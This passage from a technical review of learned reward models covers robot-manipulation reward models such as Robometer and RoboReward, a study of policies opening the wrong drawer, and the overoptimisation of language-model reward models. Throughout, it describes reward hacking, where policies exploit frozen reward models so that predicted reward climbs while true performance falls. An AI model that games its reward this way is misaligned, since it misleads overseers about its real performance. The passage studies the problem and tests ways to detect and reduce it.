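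They also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free labels that reflect regret, a comparison between every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce, and a learned reward that agrees with all the labels. The best policy for the learned reward has zero regret under that reward, so the learned reward ranks this policy's trajectories at least as high as the reference policy's. The labels agree with this ranking, so the true reward must rank the trajectories the same way.

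To test whether the repaired rewards could be reused, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on them, using three new random seeds per task. They trained these policies for longer than the ones used during the repair. At the original training length, the new policies were close to optimal on traffic control, pandemic control and glucose control, the simulated diabetes task that Laidlaw and colleagues also used. With more training, the traffic policies held steady, the pandemic policies improved, and the glucose policies eventually got worse.

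Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the best policy for the learned reward, and a training run of fixed length may end well before reaching that policy. In that case, the comparisons cover the behaviour of a partly optimised policy. Further training can lead to behaviour that scores higher under the learned reward but that raters have never compared with anything else.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible for anyone using the glucose reward, but it makes the stopping time part of the specification. A reward that is valid only for a given algorithm and number of steps can train a replacement for the original policy, but it can't safely be used with a stronger optimiser. McKinney and colleagues wanted a reward partly so that it could be used that way.

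Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, ran something close to the retraining test as a baseline. Their method screens each new experience before an agent learns from it. It predicts how the policy would develop with and without the experience, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the return predicted by the agent's current reward model and value estimate. To find out whether the screening was needed, they removed it, froze the reward model after a preliminary phase, and trained the agent on that model alone.

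The experiments used four grid worlds and three MuJoCo tasks with planted faults in the reward. In the modified HalfCheetah task, for example, a simulated sensor failure adds a bonus when the front of the body drops low at high speed. For the MuJoCo tasks, the reward model was fitted to random movement, which hardly ever triggers the bonus, so the frozen model didn't include it.

Over ten seeds, agents trained on the frozen model matched agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three MuJoCo tasks. This is much better than the earlier failures would suggest. It fits the coverage hypothesis in one respect, since a model fitted to beginners' behaviour did guide agents that were starting out. The model also had two advantages over McKinney and colleagues' models. Opryshko and colleagues fitted it to reward values, which carry more information than comparisons,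 and HalfCheetah's nearly linear reward extrapolates well from slow movement to fast.

The clearest failure came in a grid world where the shortest path crosses a punishment cell. The observed reward penalises the crossing only when a supervisor is present, while the true reward always penalises it. The supervisor was always present during the preliminary phase but absent half the time later. The reward model's predictions were wrong in the unfamiliar scenes, and nine of ten agents did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. In a tomato-watering task the agents exploited a false signal, but Opryshko and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair because their full method had extra information.

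In one of the ten simulated ant runs with a frozen model, the policy drove its predicted return far above anything achievable while its true return collapsed. The average over the ten seeds barely moved. Three seeds picked at random from those ten would have had a 70% chance of leaving out the failed run.

### How to run the retraining test

For a useful test, the experimenter first has to decide exactly what to freeze. Reward models often come with running statistics that rescale their inputs and outputs, and if those keep updating, the relearner trains on a different reward from the sampler's. McKinney and colleagues froze the output statistics in their grid worlds, and in HalfCheetah they passed the network's raw output to a new rescaling layer. Rescaling by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how easily an algorithm learns. The experimenter also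 has to choose a saved version of the reward model without looking at relearner scores, or test several, as Zhang and colleagues did with six versions of their AIRL rewards.

**Seeds.** The scores vary for two reasons, because each run of reward learning produces a different model and each relearner on the same model learns differently. With n reward models and m relearners on each, the standard error of the average return is

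$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}}$$

where σ_b is the standard deviation between models and σ_w the standard deviation between relearners on one model. Suppose both are 1,000 points. Fifty relearners on a single model give a standard error of about 1,010, McKinney and colleagues' design of ten models with five relearners each gives 346, and fifty models with one relearner each give 200. Money spent on more reward models therefore buys more precision. Several relearners per model are still worth having, because they show whether a model always fails or fails one time in five.

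The experimenter should first train the relearner for as many steps as the sampler had, then for several times more. The glucose reward would have passed a test that stopped at the original length. The experimenter should also measure true return throughout training. If it rises and then falls, the reward can be exploited, and an engineer without the true reward won't know when to stop. If the reward will be reused with another algorithm, network or body, the relearner should use that algorithm, network or body.

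True return is hard to interpret without reference points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rescale it so that the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1. The comparison should also include the sampler's return, because a relearning failure is defined relative to it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues averaged three seeds in their main comparisons. To check that seed noise hadn't produced the results, they added six more and reported the interquartile mean, which with nine seeds drops the two best and the two worst and averages the middle five. It is a stable way to compare methods, but it can hide the failures this test is meant to find. If seven relearners score 1 and two score 0, the interquartile mean is 1 and the plain mean is 0.78, but the most informative figure is that two of nine failed. Opryshko and colleagues count the seeds that score below the worst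 agent trained on the true reward, which is a simple way to define failure.

An agent can get a low true return because the learned reward is bad or because the agent failed to optimise a good one. To tell these apart, Tien and colleagues, in their work on reward misidentification, ran the frozen reward model on the final behaviour of both the sampler and the relearner and compared the total rewards.

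| Relearner's true return | Relearner's predicted return | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| close to the sampler's | any | no relearning failure under these conditions |
| much lower | higher than the sampler's | the reward model overrates bad behaviour |
| much lower | lower than the sampler's | the relearner didn't find behaviour that the model itself rates higher |

The two invented models for HalfCheetah fall into different rows. Over a 1,000-step episode, the sampler running at 8 metres per second has a predicted return of 8,000 under both models. A relearner lying still gets 12,000 under model B, so more optimisation would keep it there. Under model A it gets 6,000, and fast running still has the highest predicted return. McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis that beginners get poor guidance is consistent with both cases. Their HalfCheetah results compare only true returns, so they don't show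 which one happened.

The result in the last row of the table needs a follow-up. Training the same kind of agent on the true reward for the same number of steps shows whether the algorithm can solve the task. If it can, the experimenter can train another agent on the frozen reward model, starting from the sampler's policy. If that agent keeps behaving well, the learned reward is highest for good behaviour but gives too little guidance towards it, which a better exploration method or a few hundred comparisons of clumsy behaviour might fix. If the agent drifts away from good behaviour while its predicted return climbs, the learned reward is bad, and the relearner's failure to optimise it had hidden this.

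## 2026: Visual reward models on simulated and physical robots

The reward models in the earlier experiments each served a single task, and many read positions and speeds directly from a simulator. By 2026, several groups had trained general-purpose reward models for robot manipulation. These models take a video of a robot and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and score how well the robot followed the instruction. For a new task, an engineer writes a sentence instead of collecting comparisons or demonstrations. Usually nobody adds labels while the policy trains, so the reward model stays frozen, the condition under which Ibarz and colleagues and McKinney and colleagues had found failures.

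### How RoboReward and Robometer learn to score a video

Both models start from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it to score a whole episode from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). Their main difficulty was that public robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they made artificial failures from these in two ways. They had language models write a different instruction for the same video, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress towards putting the pepper on a shelf, and as no progress towards cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction. Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller version of RoboReward rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

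The larger version had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of 22 models on a hand-checked test set. Lee and colleagues then used it to improve a policy on a physical WidowX arm. The initial policy was a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Training changed only the starting noise. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, with Google DeepMind's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for comparison.

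| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person judging each episode | 75% | 90% |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also learns from real failed attempts. It is hard to say how complete a failed attempt is at each moment, but a program can safely assume that a successful demonstration is better than a failed attempt at the same instruction. Robometer learns from comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues' reward model did, except that a program creates them from existing recordings. Some pair a successful demonstration with a failed attempt. Others pair videos of two different tasks under the instruction for one of them, so the video of the other task loses and gets a progress score of zero. A third kind pairs a video with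 a copy in which part of the action runs backwards.

Robometer also predicts progress at every frame. The training target rises linearly over a demonstration, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. Another output gives the probability that the task is complete. Liang and colleagues trained the model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. They then tested how well it ranked failed, partial and successful attempts in scenes that were not in its training data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

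In reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is its predicted progress minus 1, and the episode ends when the predicted probability of completion passes 0.6. With this reward, a policy on a physical arm improved from 20% to 85% success in 45 minutes of practice. With the smaller RoboReward model, the same policy reached 55%.

### False positives and a nut that never reached its peg

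Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to false positives. RoboReward often gave its top score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and taught the policy to repeat the mistake. Lee and colleagues also looked for such errors, but the examples they describe come from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed. Its description of the video included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. It also gave 5 to a robot holding the toy monkey above the towel. Lee and colleagues think such errors help explain why RoboReward, too, trained worse policies than a person did.

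The visual reward model in *VLAW* (2026) judged too many attempts successful when asked for a plain yes or no. A simple partial remedy was to count an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which significantly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled recordings.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to make a simulated robot arm pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward came from an ordinary vision-language model's yes-or-no answers about whether the video showed success, with nothing to limit the model's errors. Over five seeds, the predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never solved the task. The model often reported success as soon as the robot had picked up the nut. Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar result in Hero, where the predicted return rose as the score fell,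 but the vision-language model had never been good enough to train a policy on this task.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the false positives by rewriting the instruction. A second vision-language model proposes new wordings, and a program tests each one on a few demonstrations cut off at every frame. A wording's score is the share of unfinished clips it correctly rejects plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips it accepts. In a task of putting a can in a bin, the original wording accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.749. The best new wording rejected all the unfinished clips but missed 31.2% of the finished ones, for a score of 1.007. This trade makes sense because the policy can exploit false successes, whereas missed successes slow learning. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better, including on a physical robot putting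 a lid on a pot.

The false-positive rate of zero applies only to the early parts of successful demonstrations. Like the fixed failure photographs in Singh and colleagues' work, these clips do not include failures that a learning policy can produce, such as dropping the can beside the bin.

Gumbsch and colleagues also tried RoboReward on four simulated tasks, and no policy trained with it achieved meaningful success on any of them. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies from random starting weights on 40 tasks, using only visual rewards. General models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed mainly because the policies trained on their rewards had high predicted success but low true success. The paper's own model, which writes an explanation of what has changed before it gives a score, trained successful policies on 24 tasks. The other models, including Robometer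 and RoboReward, each did so on fewer than 10.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had better results with policies that already imitated demonstrations. Three frozen visual rewards each raised average success on simulated tasks that the reward models had not seen, and a progress score helped on four tasks with physical robots. Their progress model picked the right one of eleven progress levels only 13.9% of the time, compared with about 9% for guessing. Evidently, a crude reward can still improve a policy that starts near the right behaviour. Much of the difference is probably because a random policy spends its time in states unlike any in the reward model's training data.

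### One video, nine wordings

Visual reward models take an instruction as input, which earlier reward models did not, and testing their response to it requires no new agent. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the instruction while keeping the video fixed. RoboRMBench has 2,390 trajectories and 21,673 paraphrases, about nine for each video. The paraphrases replace words with synonyms, rearrange the sentence, or turn an action into the state it should produce. Three language models checked each paraphrase, and Jeung and colleagues dropped any paraphrase that at least one model flagged as changing the meaning. In a sample of 210 paraphrases, this filter caught 24 of the 25 that people had marked as different in meaning.

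They counted how often the same video got a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another.

| Model | Synonyms | Rearranged sentence | Action restated as a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3% | 10% | 11% |

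These rates rise with the number of paraphrases, because each one is another chance for a contradiction. A single paraphrase is less likely to overturn the original verdict, and did so 10% of the time for GPT-5.1 with restated goals. The last two rows are the most informative comparison, because RoboReward is Qwen3-VL with further training on robot videos, which cut contradictions by about half or more in every column. However, Jeung and colleagues built the benchmark from RoboReward's own test set, which probably favours that model.

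When Jeung and colleagues had models pick the best of several recorded trajectories, models with more contradictions picked worse ones, even where their average errors were similar. In reinforcement learning the instruction usually stays the same, so a policy can't exploit the difference between two wordings, but the engineer's wording inadvertently determines which errors the policy can exploit. A model can also pass this consistency test by ignoring details of the instruction that should affect its output.

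### The drawer above the one requested

The experiments so far judged a reward by whether the policy succeeded more often. *CriticHack*, by Luo and colleagues, also records how the policy failed. In its main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres while the drawer above it already stands partly open. The paper defines a wrong-object failure as an execution that performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name and fails the requested task. In this task, the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out and opens the middle one by less than 54 millimetres. The outcomes are labelled from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward model does not receive.

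The starting policy, a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of executions and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the whole noise-removing network with PPO on a frozen reward, for 5,040 episodes per run, and tested every policy on the same 512 seeds. In the main runs, the reward was Robometer's probability of success at the last frame. As a control, they trained the same policy in the same way on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives changes in percentage points.

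| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with the scheme of Liang and colleagues | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Under Robometer, success rose from about 17% to 27%, which alone would suggest that training was working. But wrong-object failures rose from 14% to 25%, so the policy ended up opening the wrong drawer almost as often as the right one. The 1.6-point change under the completion signal is within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues later added three runs for each of these two rewards. In all eight Robometer runs, wrong-object failures grew more than in any of the eight control runs. The definition of wrong-object failures excludes successes that also pull the upper drawer. Counting every execution that pulled the upper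 drawer, successful or not, gives a rise of 15.7 points under Robometer and 5.0 under the control.

The per-step penalty in Liang and colleagues' scheme made opening the wrong (upper) drawer more rewarding than opening the right one. In a separate set of drawer executions, Robometer's completion test marked 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes as complete. It also did so sooner for the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the successes. Opening the upper drawer therefore ended the episode earlier and avoided about 60 steps of penalties.

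Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a physical Franka Research 3 arm in a full-size copy of the simulated scene. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and each row for trained policies combines results from three policies.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

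The difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups is 14.2 points, with a wide 95% interval (4.2 to 25.0) that excludes zero. The interval for the rise in success from 10.8% to 17.5% includes zero.

### Why a good accuracy score hid the problem

Robometer would have passed the usual accuracy check. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's executions, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. This falls to 54%, barely better than chance, for wrong-object failures, and rises to 91% for the remaining failures, in which the arm mostly achieves little.

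The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. The 512 starting executions contain 424 failures, of which 72 are wrong-object failures and 352 are not:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914=0.850$$

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would be zero, but the overall figure would still be 0.76. Tien and colleagues had a similar problem with held-out preferences, which mostly compared skilled behaviour with random behaviour. The result also qualifies a finding by Lee and colleagues, who trained policies in simulation on versions of a reward model that differed in their error on held-out videos. More accurate versions gave better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But the versions ranged from the untrained base model to a fully trained one, and a large general improvement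 can leave a particular failure in place.

Luo and colleagues traced the error by rescoring the same videos under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell to about 0.01, so Robometer does use the instruction. But when the instruction named the upper drawer, executions that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and those that opened the upper one averaged 0.60. Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup but doesn't identify which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward made the same mistake when the instruction named the upper drawer, scoring the middle drawer 4.91 out of 5 and the upper one 4.83.

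The two models' training may explain this. Robometer's training pairs some videos with the instruction for another task, but that task usually involves different objects or a different action, so the model can reject the video without working out which of two similar objects the instruction means. RoboReward's rewritten instructions include near misses, but evidently too few that require telling similar objects apart. Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

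### Which outcomes grow

Robometer scored wrong-object failures slightly below successes, and training still made them more common. The reason follows from the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, which multiplies the starting probability of an execution with score r by exp(r/β) and rescales. When β is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome with starting share $p_0$ and mean score $\bar r_c$ then ends up with a share of about

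$$p_0\,\frac{1+\bar r_c/\beta}{1+\bar r/\beta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean score of all the executions. The share rises if $\bar r_c$ is greater than $\bar r$ and falls if it is smaller. Whether the outcome scores above or below successes doesn't enter into it.

On the drawer task, scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 across all executions. These figures imply that the other failures, which made up more than two-thirds of all executions, averaged about 0.18. Suppose for simplicity that every execution scores exactly the mean for its outcome, and take β = 0.5.

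| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | exp(score/0.5) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.44 | 47.4% |

The first two outcomes grow together because both take probability from the third, which scores low. Luo and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using the individual scores of all 512 executions and choosing β to match the reward gained in training. They predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2. The calculation can only reweight behaviour that the starting policy already shows, but fine-tuning can also create new behaviour, which may explain why the predictions were too low.

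They repeated the experiment with a second starting policy, which earlier training had already exposed to both reward models, and saw the same shift in individual executions. When they compared each seed before and after Robometer training, 302 of the other failures had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures.

Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring outcome eventually crowds out everything else. With the second starting policy, Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes (0.70 versus 0.63). Luo and colleagues also trained the network from this policy while limiting it to choosing among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one such run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 executions and successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer tracking success would notice that drop. Gentler training makes the problem harder to notice but doesn't prevent it, as wrong-object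 failures rose at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point.

### Predicting the outcome with coloured cubes

In the second task, the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lies nearby. The starting policy mostly chooses a cube by its position, whatever its colour, so stacking the decoy more often means stacking the target less often. The decoy's mean score should therefore be compared with the target's mean score. Comparing it with the mean of all executions would be misleading.

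Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions. With a near-red decoy, stacks of the target averaged 0.55 from the first position and 0.73 from the second, and stacks of the decoy averaged 0.52 and 0.67. Luo and colleagues predicted before training which arrangements would go wrong.

| Position of target | Decoy | Target's mean score | Decoy's mean score | Prediction | Decoy stacks, before and after |
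|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | near-red or blue | 0.67 | 0.67 near-red, 0.17 blue | no increase | 18% → 0% |

In the last arrangement the policy trained with both decoys. It chose one position for both, and the low score of the blue decoy outweighed the high score of the near-red one. A calculation that let the policy choose separately for each colour would have wrongly predicted an increase for the near-red decoy. In the second row, the decoy's 0.52 is well above the mean of 0.34 for all executions in that arrangement, so comparing with that mean, which works for drawers, would have predicted an increase in an outcome that disappeared.

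### A check before training

The rule gives a test that an engineer can run before any optimisation:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every execution with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the executions they can replace.

Luo and colleagues applied this check to nine studies that fine-tuned the full network, and its prediction was correct in all nine. They made seven of the predictions before training. The other two were for Robometer on the drawer task, one for each of the two starting policies. The check flagged five of the nine combinations of reward and policy, and in those five the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the ground-truth reward. In the other four, it did not. The nine studies cover only two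 tasks and three starting policies, so they are far from nine independent confirmations.

Comparing wrong-object failures with successes works less well than comparing them with the average. In the restricted drawer runs with Robometer, the increase in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with how far their mean score was above the average, and of 0.10 with how well Robometer separated them from successes.

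The check needs between 120 and 512 executions, about a tenth or less of the 5,040 in one training run. On a physical robot, a person would have to label the executions from video. When Luo and colleagues scored their videos of the starting policy on the Franka arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged the reward there too.

### Putting the other objects back

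Luo and colleagues found a way to change a rejected reward without labels. After each simulated execution, a program goes back to the eight moments whose frames Robometer receives. At each one, it returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting pose, leaves the robot and the named objects where they were at that moment, and renders the image again. Robometer then scores the new video. If the instruction was to open the middle drawer and the robot opened the upper one, the new frames show the upper drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed.

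With this re-rendered reward, wrong-object failures on the drawer task averaged 0.19, below the mean of 0.27 for all executions, while successes averaged 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures, and after training their rate had risen by 1.9 points, within the margin of error. Success rose by 14.1 points, as much as with the completion signal. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, three runs ended with no decoy stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

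Two controls help to show why it works. The first rendered the final scene a second time without moving anything back. On the cube task, the three runs still ended with 91, 88 and 47 decoy stacks out of 128, so the benefit comes from moving the objects. The second control gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. Under this rule, successes on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 of 512 executions, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had involved nudging another drawer.

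Changing the instruction instead of the images didn't help. Luo and colleagues subtracted the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under the real instruction, and the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes. A success classifier trained on simulator labels raised success by 15.8 points from the second starting policy without adding wrong-object failures. But it needed 384 labelled executions for that one task, and general reward models are meant to avoid such labelling.

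Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore a past state and move objects, so a policy learning on a physical robot can't use it directly. A designer also has to specify which objects the instruction names, and the reward no longer reflects anything the robot does to the other objects. A robot that knocked a glass off the table on its way to the drawer would lose no reward, because the program would put the glass back before scoring.

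### How far the results reach

The full-network experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The physical tests cover only the drawer, with three training runs per reward. Both tasks place a similar object next to the requested one, which makes wrong-object failures easy to produce and count. The starting policies failed this way in 14% to 20% of executions. *CriticHack* does not estimate how often the problem would occur in a kitchen or a warehouse.

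The check also depends on someone having thought of the failure in advance. Luo and colleagues could count wrong-object failures because they had defined them and the simulator recorded the drawers' positions. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, an engineer using this check who had defined only spilled food as a failure would have missed a spoon that travels past the mouth.

The check cannot compare mean scores for a failure that the starting policy never produces. If a blocked camera earns a very high score but occurs once in 10,000 executions, a sample of 512 will miss it about 95% of the time, and the policy may still learn to exploit it during training. The policies that Schroeder and colleagues trained from random weights are an extreme case, because the behaviour they eventually exploit may be absent at the start. An engineer would have to repeat the check on later versions of these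 policies, with new labels each time.

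## What the control experiments anticipated about language-model reward models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a large body of text, then to imitate good answers written by people, and then, in many cases, to maximise a reward model. That last step comes directly from simulated control, so researchers could have expected the faults of control reward models to reappear in text. Most of those faults did reappear, some in an altered form.

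### The 2017 loss applied to whole texts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. The leader of this OpenAI team was Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games. A labeller read a post x and two summaries, y₀ and y₁, and picked the better one. If i is the number of the chosen summary, the reward model r minimises

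$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Since σ(a − b) equals $e^a/(e^a+e^b)$, this is the loss that Christiano and colleagues used, without ties or the allowance for random answers. The main change is that r is now a single number for each summary, which the policy receives with the last token, whereas the robot loss compared sums of rewards over the steps of two clips.

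Giving the reward only once, for the finished summary, avoids two problems seen in the control experiments. Comparisons can't determine the constant added to a learned reward, and in a maze that constant could keep an agent from ever leaving. In summarization, it adds the same amount to every summary of a post, whatever its length, so it changes no decision. The model also can't collect a reward repeatedly along the way, as an Atari agent could by stepping back and forth near a key.

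Length still affected the reward model's preferences, though. When labellers made small edits that improved summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

Stiennon and colleagues also gave up the continuous labelling that the 2017 and 2018 papers had recommended. An earlier language-model project had collected labels during training. Its policies mostly copied sentences from the source, which the labellers liked but the researchers didn't. The new team sent out large batches of comparisons, retrained on all of them, and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed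 with each other (73%). The team kept the reward model frozen while training a policy on it. To reduce the kind of error behind the simulated hand, they accepted the risk that Ibarz and colleagues had found in Atari.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" subtracted a KL penalty, $\beta\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)]$, from the reward to limit how much the policy could exploit the frozen reward model. Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The penalty kept the policy's summaries varied and similar to those the reward model had seen. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

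### Predicted reward climbs while quality falls

In the Atari game Hero, a new agent's predicted return rose while its game score fell sharply. Stiennon and colleagues looked for the same divergence in summarisation by training policies on an early reward model, with KL penalties from strong to weak, and asking labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred. The paper mentions similar behaviour in robotics and cites a 2019 project on reward sketches, so the team knew of the control precedent, although the experiment didn't depend on it.

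Human labels cost too much to trace such a curve in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore followed the control experiments and generated synthetic labels from a known reward. In place of the simulator's ground-truth reward, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of replies, held out 10%, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy.

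They did this by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence from the starting policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

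where α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. β is not the strength of a KL penalty here. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000.

Setting the derivative of the second formula to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The whole gain is gone at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is 2.7 times as far. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

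| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The proxy's own score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d. Larger proxies had a smaller β and nearly the same α. Reducing β to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises its height to 1.79.

This confirms the Atari result and also shows true quality rising before it falls. Gao and colleagues explain why label noise alone can't produce the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality still rises on average by a fraction Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) of any gain in proxy score. With equal variances, it rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never drops. They attribute the drop to replies unlike any in the training data, and give the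 example of a proxy that learns that longer answers are better because this held for all the answers in its training data. The feeding robot's reward model made the same kind of error when it learned that moving the spoon further along was always better.

McKinney and colleagues cite experiments with hand-written rewards in which more capable agents sometimes exploited the reward more and did worse on the true reward. By contrast, when Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Their comparison covers only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

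Some methods adjust a language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using win rates judged by the language model GPT-4 in place of gold reward. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require a frozen reward network, and a fixed set of comparisons can be enough to cause it. The exact formula is less certain, since a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

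Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much the number of comparisons matters. Suppose the quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and every other reply is, as far as anyone can tell, average. The policy can at best choose the best of the compared replies, and the best of N normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. If a fraction p of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K, the gain is at most

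$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

When K is large, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 4.2σ to 5.2σ, even in the most favourable case, p = 1. The formula also suggests that the optimisation budget K should grow like log(pM), since a smaller K wastes labels and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

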